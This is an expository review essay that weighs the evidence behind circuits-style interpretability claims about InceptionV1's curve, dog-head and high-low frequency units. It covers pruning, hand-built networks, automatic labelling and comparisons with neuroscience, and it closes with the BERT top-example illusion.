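The group calculated the numbers in these grids by multiplying two sets of weights together. In the network, a set of 1 × 1 filters compresses mixed3a's output into a few intermediate channels, a ReLU sets their negative values to zero, and the 5 × 5 filters then process the result. The group's calculation ignores the ReLU.

Multiplying weights through an intermediate layer ignores the ReLU, which can make the resulting weight misleading. Suppose an intermediate channel computes A − 2B from two early units, and the curve unit gives that channel a weight of −1. Multiplying out gives −1 for A and +2 for B, so B seems to excite the curve unit. But when B fires alone, the channel's total is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the curve unit receives nothing. B can only cancel inhibition from A. Such effects seem unlikely to produce a whole family of curve-shaped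 patterns that rotate with the units, so the overall layout is probably reliable, though the sign or size of any one weight is less so.

Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest that something other than curves makes the units fire, but acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. Mixed3a has 256 units, so each curve detector has 25 × 256 = 6,400 multiplied-out weights. If 100 of them had a size of 1 and the other 6,300 a size of 0.02, the sizes of the small ones would add up to 126 and those of the large ones to 100. How much the small ones matter would then depend on whether their contributions usually cancel, which nobody can tell from their size.

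Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies the choice of connections in a hand-made circuit diagram, and how much of the unit's behaviour remains when all the other connections are removed. Their program ranks the grids of weights that lead to a unit, deletes the lowest-ranked ones without retraining the network, and correlates the unit's old and new activations on 2,000 photographs. They tested it on 60 random units in each of several networks, including Inception.

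Rankings based on gradients, which estimate how much each grid affects the unit, worked better than rankings based on the size of the weights. So picking out the largest weights in a diagram by eye, as people naturally do, is not the best way to find the connections that matter. The results otherwise supported the circuits approach fairly well. For one unit in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 grids were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the unit's original ones, but other units lost their behaviour quickly as the program deleted more grids.

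Because the sample was random, it gives little information about 3b:379 in particular. The obvious experiment is to keep only that unit's inputs from line detectors and early curve detectors, then correlate its activations on photographs with the original ones. A high correlation would mean that the unexplained weights have little effect on photographs, while a low one would mean that the readable part isn't most of the circuit.

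### A curve detector built by hand

The seventh argument avoids some of these problems because it uses a network built from scratch. Olah set the network's weights by hand, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Shah reports that the network has about 50,000 weights and that the author set them without looking at the original network.

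On drawn curves, the group reports that the hand-set units approximate the trained ones, and *Zoom In* says that they "significantly mimic" them. A single figure for the match, such as a correlation over all the drawings, would be more informative than these qualitative descriptions. Shah also notes that the hand-set units, unlike the trained ones, aren't robust to colour and texture.

That difference matters because tolerance of colour and texture is part of the generality claim. The hand-built network reproduces how the units respond to the shape of a curve, but not everything that makes them useful on photographs. Some of what is missing probably comes from inputs that the simplified account leaves out. The equivariance article describes one candidate, in which colour contrast units excite a line detector when the colour changes across the line and inhibit it when the colour changes along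 the line. This works for contrasts of every hue, so the line detector can respond to an edge whatever its colours are.

The experiment does show that the proposed method works. A wrong idea about how lines combine into curves would very likely have produced units that responded to the wrong drawings. The experiment also depends less on feature visualization than the other two arguments about weights do. Visualizations may have helped Olah work out the method, but a misleading picture could not make a hand-built network detect curves.

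It can't show that InceptionV1 uses this method and no other, as the invented arch unit illustrates. If we delete all the unit's cup weights, the four totals in the table become 5, −6, −0.6 and −3, and the outputs after ReLU are still 5, 0, 0 and 0. The two versions match on those four images, though only the full unit has inhibition from opposing curves. They differ when a cup rests on top of the arch, so that both pass through row 2. The full unit's total is then 8 − 6 − 3 = −1, so it outputs 0, while the version without cup weights outputs 5.

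Units that match on clean drawings may therefore still differ on cluttered photographs, where several shapes overlap. Comparing their values before ReLU would reveal some of these differences, as would running the hand-built units on photographs from ImageNet.

### What later layers do with curves

The sixth argument is based on the weights that lead out of the curve units. The next module, mixed4a, contains spiral detectors, boundary detectors and the network's first units for three-dimensional shape. Olah and colleagues found that these units take input from the curve detectors in the expected way.

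The simplest case is a circle unit, which has positive weights from the arch detector at the top of its filter, the cup detector at the bottom, and detectors for the other orientations in between. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* reports the same arrangement at two scales, with small curves feeding a small circle unit in mixed3a and the ten curve detectors feeding a large one in mixed4a.

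The positions of these weights make them better evidence than a list of plausible connections. If 3b:379 responded to something that merely accompanies curves, such as clock numerals, we would have no particular reason to expect its weights to sit at one place on the rim of a circle unit and its neighbour's a little further round.

Hamblin and colleagues found something similar in AlexNet with a different method. They studied a unit that seems to detect concentric circles, and measured its response to drawn quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations. They then used their program to find the connections behind its response to one arc. The reduced circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A circuit for an arc at a different rotation shared less than a tenth of its connections with the first. So this circle detector does seem to consist of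 separate parts for separate orientations, as the circuits account of InceptionV1 would suggest. The unit also responded negatively to drawn right-angle corners, and separate connections accounted for different corner angles.

The weights into circle units don't show whether the ten curve detectors are separate or are samples of one continuous angle. Each orientation has its own place on the circle, which is consistent with separate detectors, but a network that sampled a continuous angle at ten points would need the same weights.

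The argument from use is also open to selective reading. Curve detectors connect to many units in mixed4a, and the circle and spiral units are the ones a person would expect. One of the group's possible explanations for combing is that the units help to detect fur. Ranking all the later units by how much they draw on 3b:379, before looking up their labels, would show whether fur units are near the top. The ranking would be better evidence about the purity claim than the list of circles and spirals, which hardly bears on it.

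### Weights and the names of units

A grid of weights can't be interpreted without knowing which two units it connects. Olah's slides divide reverse engineering into understanding all the units correctly and then understanding the weights between them. According to the slides, the group often uses feature visualizations as "variable names" because a picture is easier to remember than a label like 4b:409. If those names are wrong, the interpretation of the weights will be wrong too, though it may still seem coherent.

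Olah estimated at the time that the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of the units in the early layers. The remaining early units also have weights into the curve detectors, and no one can interpret those weights yet.

The evidence for the curve circuit depends less on visualizations than this suggests. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so a person can view them as small images without an optimizer. The curve units are close enough to the input that a researcher can work up to them from the first layer. The group also tested the early curve detectors in mixed3a and the ten in mixed3b with drawn curves, so it knew the preferred orientations of both sets without any visualization.

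A version of the fifth argument could use only those drawings. A researcher would order the units in both layers by preferred angle, then check whether the weight between each pair is positive when their angles are close and negative when they are opposite. Because the angles would come entirely from the drawings, a fault in feature visualization could not produce the pattern. The published weights suggest the test would succeed for early curves, but the group's published drawings help less with the line detectors and unnamed units that its account also includes.

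Another problem with names, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, is that a single unit may be the wrong thing to name. For example, one unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and the sparse autoencoder separated it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. A weight into such a unit affects both features, so a diagram that gives the unit one label would hide the weight's effect on one of them.

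The difficulty grows in later layers. Bozoukov (2025) says in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* that polysemantic units limited the earlier circuits work in those layers, and instead traces connections between sparse autoencoder features in the mixed4 modules. The paper includes a circuit that runs from animals facing left or right to animal faces and then to dog fur and legs. It doesn't test the curve detectors' weights.

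### Predicting what an edit will do

Olah and colleagues judge a circuit claim by whether it predicts the effect of editing the weights. On the account above, setting all of 3b:379's weights from opposing early curves to zero should barely change its response to a well-placed arc, but opposing curves should no longer produce its most negative values. In the invented unit, the same edit leaves the response to the arch at 5 and raises the response to the cup from −9 to −3.

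Neither *Zoom In* nor the equivariance article reports an edit of this kind to the curve units. *Curve Detectors* lists circuit editing among the techniques the work produced. It suggests that an edit might remove combing, but reports no result. The closest thing to such a test is the hand-built network, which involves comparing two separate circuits instead of changing one.

The example in Olah's slides comes from the dog-head circuit. When the group removed the unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This prediction is good because it is specific. Removing almost any useful unit will do some damage, but there is no obvious reason for general damage to affect animals facing one way more than the other. The prediction concerns a whole unit, though, rather than the individual weights that a circuit diagram shows.

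Later work on vision transformers shows why the effect of an edit should be compared with that of a random edit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds curve features in the second layer of a transformer, each with its own angle and together covering the full circle. It then builds circuits from such features for whole-image classification, removes the chosen features at one layer and measures how much the connected features in later layers fall. In one transformer, the score was 54.5% for the circuits the method found and 35.6% for circuits chosen at random. Random removal therefore accounted for much of the effect, and reporting only the 54.5% would have made the connections look more special than they are.

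The group did make one successful prediction about curves, but it concerned which units would form. For the equivariance article, the researchers trained a network on ImageNet with half its units forced to come in 16 rotated copies. Its mixed3b layer developed counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. The model's accuracy was very poor because they didn't try to tune it, but it could easily have learned something else, so the result supports the idea that rotated curve detectors are natural for such a network to learn. It doesn't show whether anyone has read the weights of 3b:379 correctly.

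Žukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test whether a proposed circuit explains the network's behavior. They make a second version of each photograph by cutting out the object and filling in the gap, and run the network on both versions. They then give the connections in the circuit their values from the original photograph and all other connections their values from the altered one. If the circuit is right, the network should still behave as it does on the original.

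A researcher could do the same with two versions of a photograph of a clock, one intact and one with the curved rim painted out. The connections to 3b:379 from lines and early curves would carry values from the intact photograph, and the thousands of other connections would carry values from the edited one. If the unit fired nearly as strongly as it does for the intact photograph, the readable weights would account for its response to a real, cluttered photograph.

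## Circuits claims that rest mainly on visualizations

Few other units in InceptionV1 have had as much attention as the ten curve detectors, which make up less than 1% of the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers. Later layers contain thousands more units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* calls the curve detectors "likely the best characterised neurons" in the network, so they are a poor guide to how well anyone has tested the rest.

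The circuits group thought that much less evidence was often enough. Olah and colleagues wrote that a visualization and dataset examples alone are "already quite a strong argument" for a label, because the visualization establishes a causal link and the dataset examples show how the unit behaves in practice, including whether anything else excites it. The work of Geirhos and colleagues seriously undermines the causal half of this argument. Dataset examples are better supported, since Borowski and colleagues found that people learn more from them than from visualizations, but they still don't separate a cause from whatever accompanies it. How much this weakens a particular claim depends on what other evidence the group had for it.

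### Sorting the first 1,056 units

In 2020, the group published a taxonomy of the units in InceptionV1's first five layers: three plain convolutional layers (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2) and the modules mixed3a and mixed3b. The taxonomy grew out of Olah's project to think at least briefly about every unit in the network. The group sorted the units into families, such as Gabor filters, line detectors, fur detectors and boundary detectors, using visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights into and out of each unit.

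The effort ranged from a few minutes for many units to whole articles for a few families. At five minutes each, all 1,056 units would take about 88 hours. Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs for 3b:379 alone. The group said that the families were ad hoc, and that it suspected some were real but had low confidence in others.

The taxonomy is safest near the input, where people can view the first layer's weights as small images. Mixed3b is much harder to classify. It has 480 of the 1,056 units, and the group found many with no simple description, including some that seemed to be steps toward detecting animal body parts but also responded to many other things.

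Feature visualizations were supposed to isolate what causes a unit in mixed3b to activate. Without them, the dataset examples still show what kind of photograph excites the unit, and the weights still show which earlier units matter to it. That is probably enough to show that a dozen units at regularly spaced angles belong to one family, though not always to show what they detect, and it is weak support for an unusual label on a single unit.

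### Whiskers or cats

The group compared its taxonomy with Network Dissection, an automatic labelling method from MIT. Network Dissection runs a unit on photographs in which people have marked objects, textures and colours. It finds the area where the unit fires strongly and compares it with the area of each marked concept. The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

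The unit gets the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above a threshold.

The two methods often disagreed about mixed3b. Network Dissection classified units that looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors in their dataset examples as weak detectors of something else, often an object that such an early layer seems unlikely to recognize. Its best match for unit 3b:372 was "cat", but the group thought that the unit detects whiskers pointing left.

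Suppose a cat covers 1,000 pixels of a photograph, its whiskers cover 60 of them, and a unit fires on exactly the whiskers. The unit's IoU with "cat" is 60/1,000 = 0.06. If nobody marked whiskers in the dataset, "cat" may be the best label available. Scores this low count as matches. MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a page of Network Dissection results, labels a first-layer unit "sky" with a score of 0.06. A first-layer unit sees only a small patch of pixels, so it more likely responds to a colour or brightness common in skies.

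This doesn't prove that the group was right about 3b:372. Its label came from people looking at pictures, while Network Dissection at least applied the same measurement to every unit. But the labels make different predictions, and a researcher could test them with a few edited photographs:

| Image | If the unit detects cats | If it detects left-pointing whiskers |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with its whiskers painted out | Fires | Stays silent |
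| Seal with whiskers pointing left | Stays silent | Fires |
| Cat that excites the unit, mirrored | Fires | Fires weakly or not at all |

If the unit also fired for dry grass or the bristles of a broom, both labels would be too narrow.

Some labelling methods include a test of this general kind. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) describes a program that proposes a label, runs the unit on images of the labelled thing and on other images, and counts how many in each set raise its activation to at least 80% of its maximum. For one unit, the test rejected the program's first suggestion, "night table", and accepted its second, "pillow". *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) uses a significance test. For one unit of a vision transformer, a poor label failed the test with a p-value of 0.35,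 while the method's own labels all had p-values below 0.005.

Either test would catch a label unrelated to what the unit detects, but neither would help much with 3b:372. Photographs of cats usually contain whiskers, so they would excite a whisker detector more than other photographs do, and the label "cat" would pass both tests.

### Independent checks of the labels

Nobody seems to have published a blind repeat of the taxonomy, in which new people label the same units without seeing the original labels. The closest work is Gorton's 2024 paper, which applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers.

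Gorton's autoencoder work supports the taxonomy in some places and corrects it in others. The group had been unable to categorize unit 44 of conv2d1, and the autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges, so the group was probably right not to label it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the circuits series, gives unit 3b:376 as an example of an object boundary detector. Gorton found that it prefers boundaries with fur on one side, so the original label was incomplete rather than wrong.

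Gorton relied mainly on dataset examples and on visualizations made with the 2017 recipe, so a fault in the visualizations could affect both sets of labels. The dataset examples were better chosen than usual, though, because Gorton sampled them from ten bands of activation between zero and the maximum. This reduces the risk of judging a unit only by the photographs that activate it most.

Researchers have mostly applied newer automatic methods to other networks. *LINE* (2026) labels units in vision transformers, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels units in ResNets and sparse autoencoder features from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* also tests whether an AI model writes better labels when it sees contrasting images, which are what is needed to choose between labels like "cat" and "whiskers". The circuits group published its taxonomy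 as data files, so someone could run these methods on mixed3b and compare the labels with fairly little effort.

### Dog heads facing left and right

Olah and colleagues made their "strong argument" remark about a unit that they believed responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The unit's visualization shows a geometry impossible in a real dog, but they found it informative, and the dataset examples were consistent with it.

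Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit across four layers. For three layers, the network keeps separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other. In the fourth, it combines them in units that respond to both directions. This surprised the researchers because the network could have ignored direction and detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

A simplified version shows what the difference amounts to. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place in the image. The circuit computes

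L = max(0, l − r), R = max(0, r − l), U = L + R

while a jumble detector computes J = l + r.

| Evidence in the image | l | r | Circuit (U) | Jumble detector (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right-facing head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both in the same place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A researcher can't tell these detectors apart with ordinary photographs of dogs, but could test them without any visualizations by superimposing a dog's head on its own mirror image and seeing whether the response falls. In the real network it probably wouldn't fall to zero, because, according to Olah and colleagues, some more direct paths bypass the left and right units.

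The weights therefore give decent support to the claim that the circuit responds whichever way the head faces, but much less to the claim that it detects dogs. The second claim depends on knowing that the earlier units detect dogs' eyes, snouts and fur, and those labels come largely from pictures.

The dataset examples are weaker evidence for "dog" than they seem, because ImageNet contains so many dogs. Suppose it has 100 categories of dog and 20 of other animals with similar heads, and that a unit responds equally to all of them. Dogs would then make up about 83% of the unit's top photographs. A viewer shown nine of these would see only dogs about 19% of the time, since (100/120)⁹ ≈ 0.19, and would see seven or eight dogs quite often. Olah and colleagues suggested rendering dog heads from a 3D model at different angles. Rendering foxes, bears and sheep in the same way would test whether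 the unit responds specifically to dogs.

### The cat-and-car unit

Unit 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, is the group's main example of a polysemantic unit. Such units make weights much harder to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Dataset examples are enough to show that the unit responds to both cats and cars. To support the stronger claim that it isn't responding to something cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues cite feature visualization, which produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The later criticism damages this part of the argument. Different pictures can excite a unit and still have something in common. For example, headlights on either side of a grille somewhat resemble eyes on either side of a nose, although cat legs are hard to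 explain this way.

We could answer the question from the weights, because a unit's activation before ReLU is a sum of contributions from earlier units. If cat faces and cars excite 4e:55 through different earlier units, the unit combines two features, and if they excite it through the same ones, they share a feature.

*PURE* (2024) automates this idea for ResNets. It takes the 100 images that activate a unit most, calculates how much each lower-level unit contributed to each response, and groups the images by those contributions. Some units split cleanly into two. *DUNE* (2026) divides a unit's weights among several new units that add up exactly to the old one, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. Neither method needs a synthetic image to find the split.

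Sorting by what the images show is less reliable. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), one unit responds to apples, sports and a few images dominated by a net-like pattern, and the method separates the unit into two directions. Sports scenes often contain nets, so it isn't obvious which of these are unrelated. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes units with logical combinations of labels. For a unit that seems to detect plants, a label with three terms joined by "or" has an IoU of 0.130, versus 0.098 for the best single term. A "cat or car" label would probably suit 4e:55 in the same way. But adding alternatives tends to raise the score whether or not they are related, so a higher score wouldn't show that the unit has two separate causes.

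The group had some evidence from weights about why such units exist, but that evidence was about other units. A unit in mixed4c seems to detect cars by looking for windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mostly seem to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it saves units, because a later layer can still tell dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear together.

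### A guess that led to a test

High-low frequency detectors show that visualizations can be useful even to someone who doesn't trust them. Spatial frequency is how finely a pattern varies, so hair has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. The visualizations of 15 units in mixed3a have a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. Nobody had expected to find such units, so the hypothesis came from the visualizations.

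The dataset examples fit the guess that the units detect fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Many show a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, against a blurred background. Others show a change of texture with no edge between two objects, which suggests that the units aren't simply boundary detectors. The researchers then generated patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other, and varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all orientations. The guess could have failed this test, because the patterns contained no feathers, animals or optimized pixels.

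The weights gave a further check. For each detector, the researchers approximated the weight from earlier unit j at position p in the filter as

W(p, j) ≈ s₁(p) · c₁(j) + s₂(p) · c₂(j)

where c₁ and c₂ say how much each earlier unit belongs to one of two groups, and s₁ and s₂ say where in the filter each group excites or inhibits the detector. When the researchers showed these groups patterns of a single frequency, one group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Where one excites the detector, the other inhibits it.

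The visualizations show only greens and magentas on the fine side, which a viewer might take for a colour preference. Based on this analysis, the article suggests instead that these colours appear because they slightly excite the fine-pattern group in the layer below.

The researchers then ranked the units in mixed3b by the size of their weights from the detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. The ranking also includes units that don't fit the expected explanation, which makes it more convincing than a list of chosen examples. But the names of those mixed3b units still come from the taxonomy, so the evidence about what the detectors are used for is weaker than the evidence about what activates them.

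### The same features in other networks

The claim that networks share features has the least support of Olah and colleagues' general claims, and they called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, and showed the visualizations side by side. They acknowledged that two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur texture and a dog's body.

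Similar visualizations are also weak evidence here because some of the resemblance may come from the method if researchers use the same optimizer with the same restrictions on both networks. Comparisons that don't depend on the visualizations avoid this problem.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* improves on the first article in this respect. It reports families of these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all 29% to 33% of the way through the network, and each family covers the full circle of orientations. Splitting the weights into two groups, as above, gave much the same arrangement in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet. But the researchers used visualizations to identify the groups in those networks as fine and coarse. An AlexNet trained on photographs of places had only three candidate detectors.

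The obvious next step would be to show the same drawn patterns to every network and compare the tuning curves. This would work for curves and frequencies, and later researchers did find curve features covering the full range of orientations in a vision transformer. It would be much harder for dog heads, and there is very little evidence that networks also share features in later layers.

### Similar cells in mice

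Olah and colleagues also speculated that networks might predict features that biologists had not yet found in brains. They wrote that a successful prediction would be extremely strong evidence for their claim, and that some neuroscientists had told them high-low frequency detectors were a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording from cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's responses. For each cell, they then optimized one image that should excite it most and 20 very different images that should each produce at least 85% of that response. The next day, they showed the mice these images while recording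 from the same cells.

Many cells have a field of view in two parts. One part responds best to a fixed pattern, while the other responds to almost any piece of a particular texture. In about three quarters of the cells, the texture part is tuned to higher frequencies than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

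The evidence for the two-part structure comes from living animals. Images built from a fixed part and a texture part produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images built from a single texture produced only 31%. The evidence about object boundaries comes from the trained networks that stood in for the cells. In those networks, 99% of the cells preferred images with a boundary, and for 39% of the cells the preferred boundary was a difference in frequency alone.

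The match is encouraging, but it falls short of the confirmed prediction that Olah and colleagues had in mind. The mouse study looked for any tolerance to changes in an image, and it compares the cells with artificial networks only in its discussion. Nobody has tested the mouse cells and the units in mixed3a on the same frequency patterns. The two groups also had some contact, since Olah and colleagues thank Sophia Sanborn, one of the mouse study's authors, for discussing connections with neuroscience.

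The mouse study used optimized images to form hypotheses about what a cell responds to, then tested those hypotheses in other ways, much as Geirhos and colleagues recommend. To check the images against photographs, the researchers used the trained networks to search more than 41 million natural image patches. They predicted that only 0.006% of the patches would excite a cell as strongly as the synthetic images do. Those patches looked much like the synthetic images but were less varied. A similar search for each of the 15 units in mixed3a would be much easier because researchers can run InceptionV1 itself instead of a model of it.

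## What evidence a claim about a unit should meet

When Ding and colleagues tested their mouse cells, they could use methods that neuroscientists had developed over decades. Researchers who study artificial networks have no such shared practice. Olah and colleagues compared their field to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a science without a paradigm, in which researchers disagree about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge the results. They described three ways to judge work on interpretability:

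- Researchers from machine learning often want benchmarks, shared tests that give each method a score.
- Researchers who study how people use computers may prefer user studies, which measure whether a method helps anyone.
- A researcher can also treat a network as a biologist treats an organism, and make claims about it that an experiment could prove false.

Olah and colleagues favoured the approach from biology, because benchmarks and user studies mostly measure whether a method is useful, not whether a statement about a network is true. This seems right for claims about a single unit, since no average score for feature visualization can show whether 3b:379 detects curves. But user studies still matter, because anyone who labels a unit from a picture relies on human judgement, and the Tübingen experiments measured how often that judgement is wrong.

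Olah and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of this approach. A claim about a few units is far smaller than a claim about what the whole network does, and they could only hope that enough small claims would eventually add up to an account of the network.

### Methods borrowed from neuroscience

Olah and colleagues wrote that their seven arguments seem to "meet the evidentiary standards we understand to be used in neuroscience". Advice from neuroscientists had shaped their work, and they credited Brian Wandell in particular with pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves and families of units.

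Meeting a field's standards is only reassuring if the standards are good. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested common neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and recorded the transistors as if they were brain cells.

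For the tuning analysis, Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted the counts against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The curves probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

They also disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 186 transistors, this stopped exactly one of the three games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Even the complete wiring diagram was little help. A program sorted some of the transistors into types by their connections, but that came nowhere near explaining how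 the processor works.

This is a serious objection to an argument that relies on tuning curves and wiring, but it has several answers. One is that Jonas and Kording did not control pixel brightness in their tuning analysis. Brightness changed along with everything else in the game, so they could not separate its effect. The circuits group drew its own curves and could change the orientation while keeping the rest of the drawing the same. Jonas and Kording recommend something similar when they say they would have learned more from experiments that isolate one computation.

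They also say that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The circuits group had a theory of how lines combine into curves, and checked the weights against it instead of using a program to sort them.

Someone could also object that a chip is too unlike a brain or a neural network for the comparison to matter. Jonas and Kording accept that readers should be cautious about generalizing, but see little reason to think the methods would work better on brains. Their point is hard to dismiss, because a method that gives misleading results on a simple system we already understand needs some defence before anyone trusts it on a harder one.

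The best answer is probably that the two projects had different goals. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the processor computes. Their tuning curves accurately measured how a transistor's activity varied with brightness, but it would be a mistake to infer the transistor's job from them. Similarly, a tuning curve is good evidence that 3b:379 responds to curves but weak evidence of what the network uses it for. Jonas and Kording note that a neuron can show tuning whether it performs a calculation or merely comes before or after it.

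They also mention a stricter standard, that understanding a part means being able to replace it with an artificial one. For the curve detectors, this would mean replacing InceptionV1's trained units with the hand-built ones and measuring how much the network's classifications change.

### Three assumptions behind a picture

Leavitt and Morcos, two researchers at Facebook, worried less about neuroscience than about intuition. In a 2020 position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they argue that a striking image can make people feel that they understand a unit whether or not the image represents it accurately. Visualizations of single units, they say, encourage three potentially misleading assumptions:

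1. The visualization is representative of the unit's behaviour.
2. The unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task or of the network's behaviour.
3. The unit's behaviour is representative of the network's behaviour.

Ferenc Huszár gives the example of a unit that responds to random noise, which looks like static on an old television. The image that activates it most strongly may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

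If each of the n numbers in an image varies independently around grey, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable single image is plain grey, because every number is then at its average. But the typical distance of a noise image from grey is about √n. For an InceptionV1 input, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388, and practically every noise image lies within a few units of that distance. A unit that scored images by how probable they are as noise would therefore give its highest score to plain grey, which noise almost never produces.

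The circuits group checked this assumption for 3b:379 with photographs and drawn curves, and it held up fairly well. Leavitt and Morcos cite Olah and colleagues' 2020 article among works that make claims based only on visualization or qualitative properties. That criticism is unfair for the curve detector work but more accurate for units that the group labelled in a few minutes.

Leavitt and Morcos challenge the second and third assumptions by citing experiments in which researchers removed units. In one, removing a unit that seemed to track a text's sentiment barely affected the network's ability to detect it. They also trained networks with a penalty that discouraged units from responding selectively to one category, and found that such selectivity was largely unnecessary. Neither result is direct evidence about curve detectors, which respond to a shape found in many categories. But a unit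 can respond clearly to something without the network depending on that unit.

Leavitt and Morcos then show how to turn a vague claim into one that could fail, with curves as the example:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Main weakness or strength |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective units are the foundation of how networks function | Nobody can say what would disprove it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, there should be selective units | They might exist without being important |
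| Average | If selectivity is necessary for accuracy, removing selective units should reduce accuracy | Names an experiment and a result |
| Strong | Removing curve-selective units should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | Predicts where the damage will be and how large |

The strong version also tests a rival explanation, that the network relies on curve information spread over many units. If it does, removing a direction that combines those units should do more damage than removing single units. For InceptionV1, a researcher could remove the ten units, then the curve features that Gorton found or the curve block that Fel and colleagues found, and compare the effects on photographs of round objects.

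By this scale, the main claim about the curve detectors, that units of a certain kind exist, is weak. But Leavitt and Morcos accept that proof of existence can be informative when there was strong evidence against it, and Olah and colleagues were writing for readers who doubted that networks had meaningful units beyond the first layers. The existence claim was worth making, but it doesn't show that the network needs the units.

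### When the top examples mislead

Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to show where an example lies in the full distribution. An experiment on language shows the danger of ignoring this advice most clearly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer.

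On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples were about historical events and mostly began with a date. On sentences from novels, its top examples described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear and confident label.

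To see how common this was, annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences came from the top of a range or were random. Two annotators had to agree before a pattern counted:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets with an agreed pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

On average, a neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The most worrying result is that a random mixture of neurons produced top examples as meaningful as a single neuron's. Convincing top examples were therefore no evidence that a neuron was special.

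Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of language, the model places similar sentences close together (so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another), and people see patterns that aren't there. They also found that some words become steadily more or less common from the lowest fifth of a neuron's activations to the highest. This was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, against 1.7% expected by chance, but of only 1.9% in all four datasets. So some neurons do respond to something consistent, but finding it requires looking at the full range of activations in several datasets.

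The result may not fully apply to InceptionV1. BERT's last layer doesn't pass each neuron through its own ReLU, so there is less reason to expect its individual neurons to be interpretable. But evidence from photographs has the same weakness. ImageNet also covers a narrow range of images, and nine top photographs are less than a thousandth of one per cent of its 1.2 million.

Suppose a unit's strongest activations all come from curves, but 30% of its moderate ones come from fur. The top nine photographs would show only curves. Twenty photographs drawn at random from the moderate activations would almost certainly include fur, since the chance of missing it is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.1%. If fur accounted for only 5% of the moderate activations, the chance of missing it would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so detecting a rare second cause takes a much larger sample.

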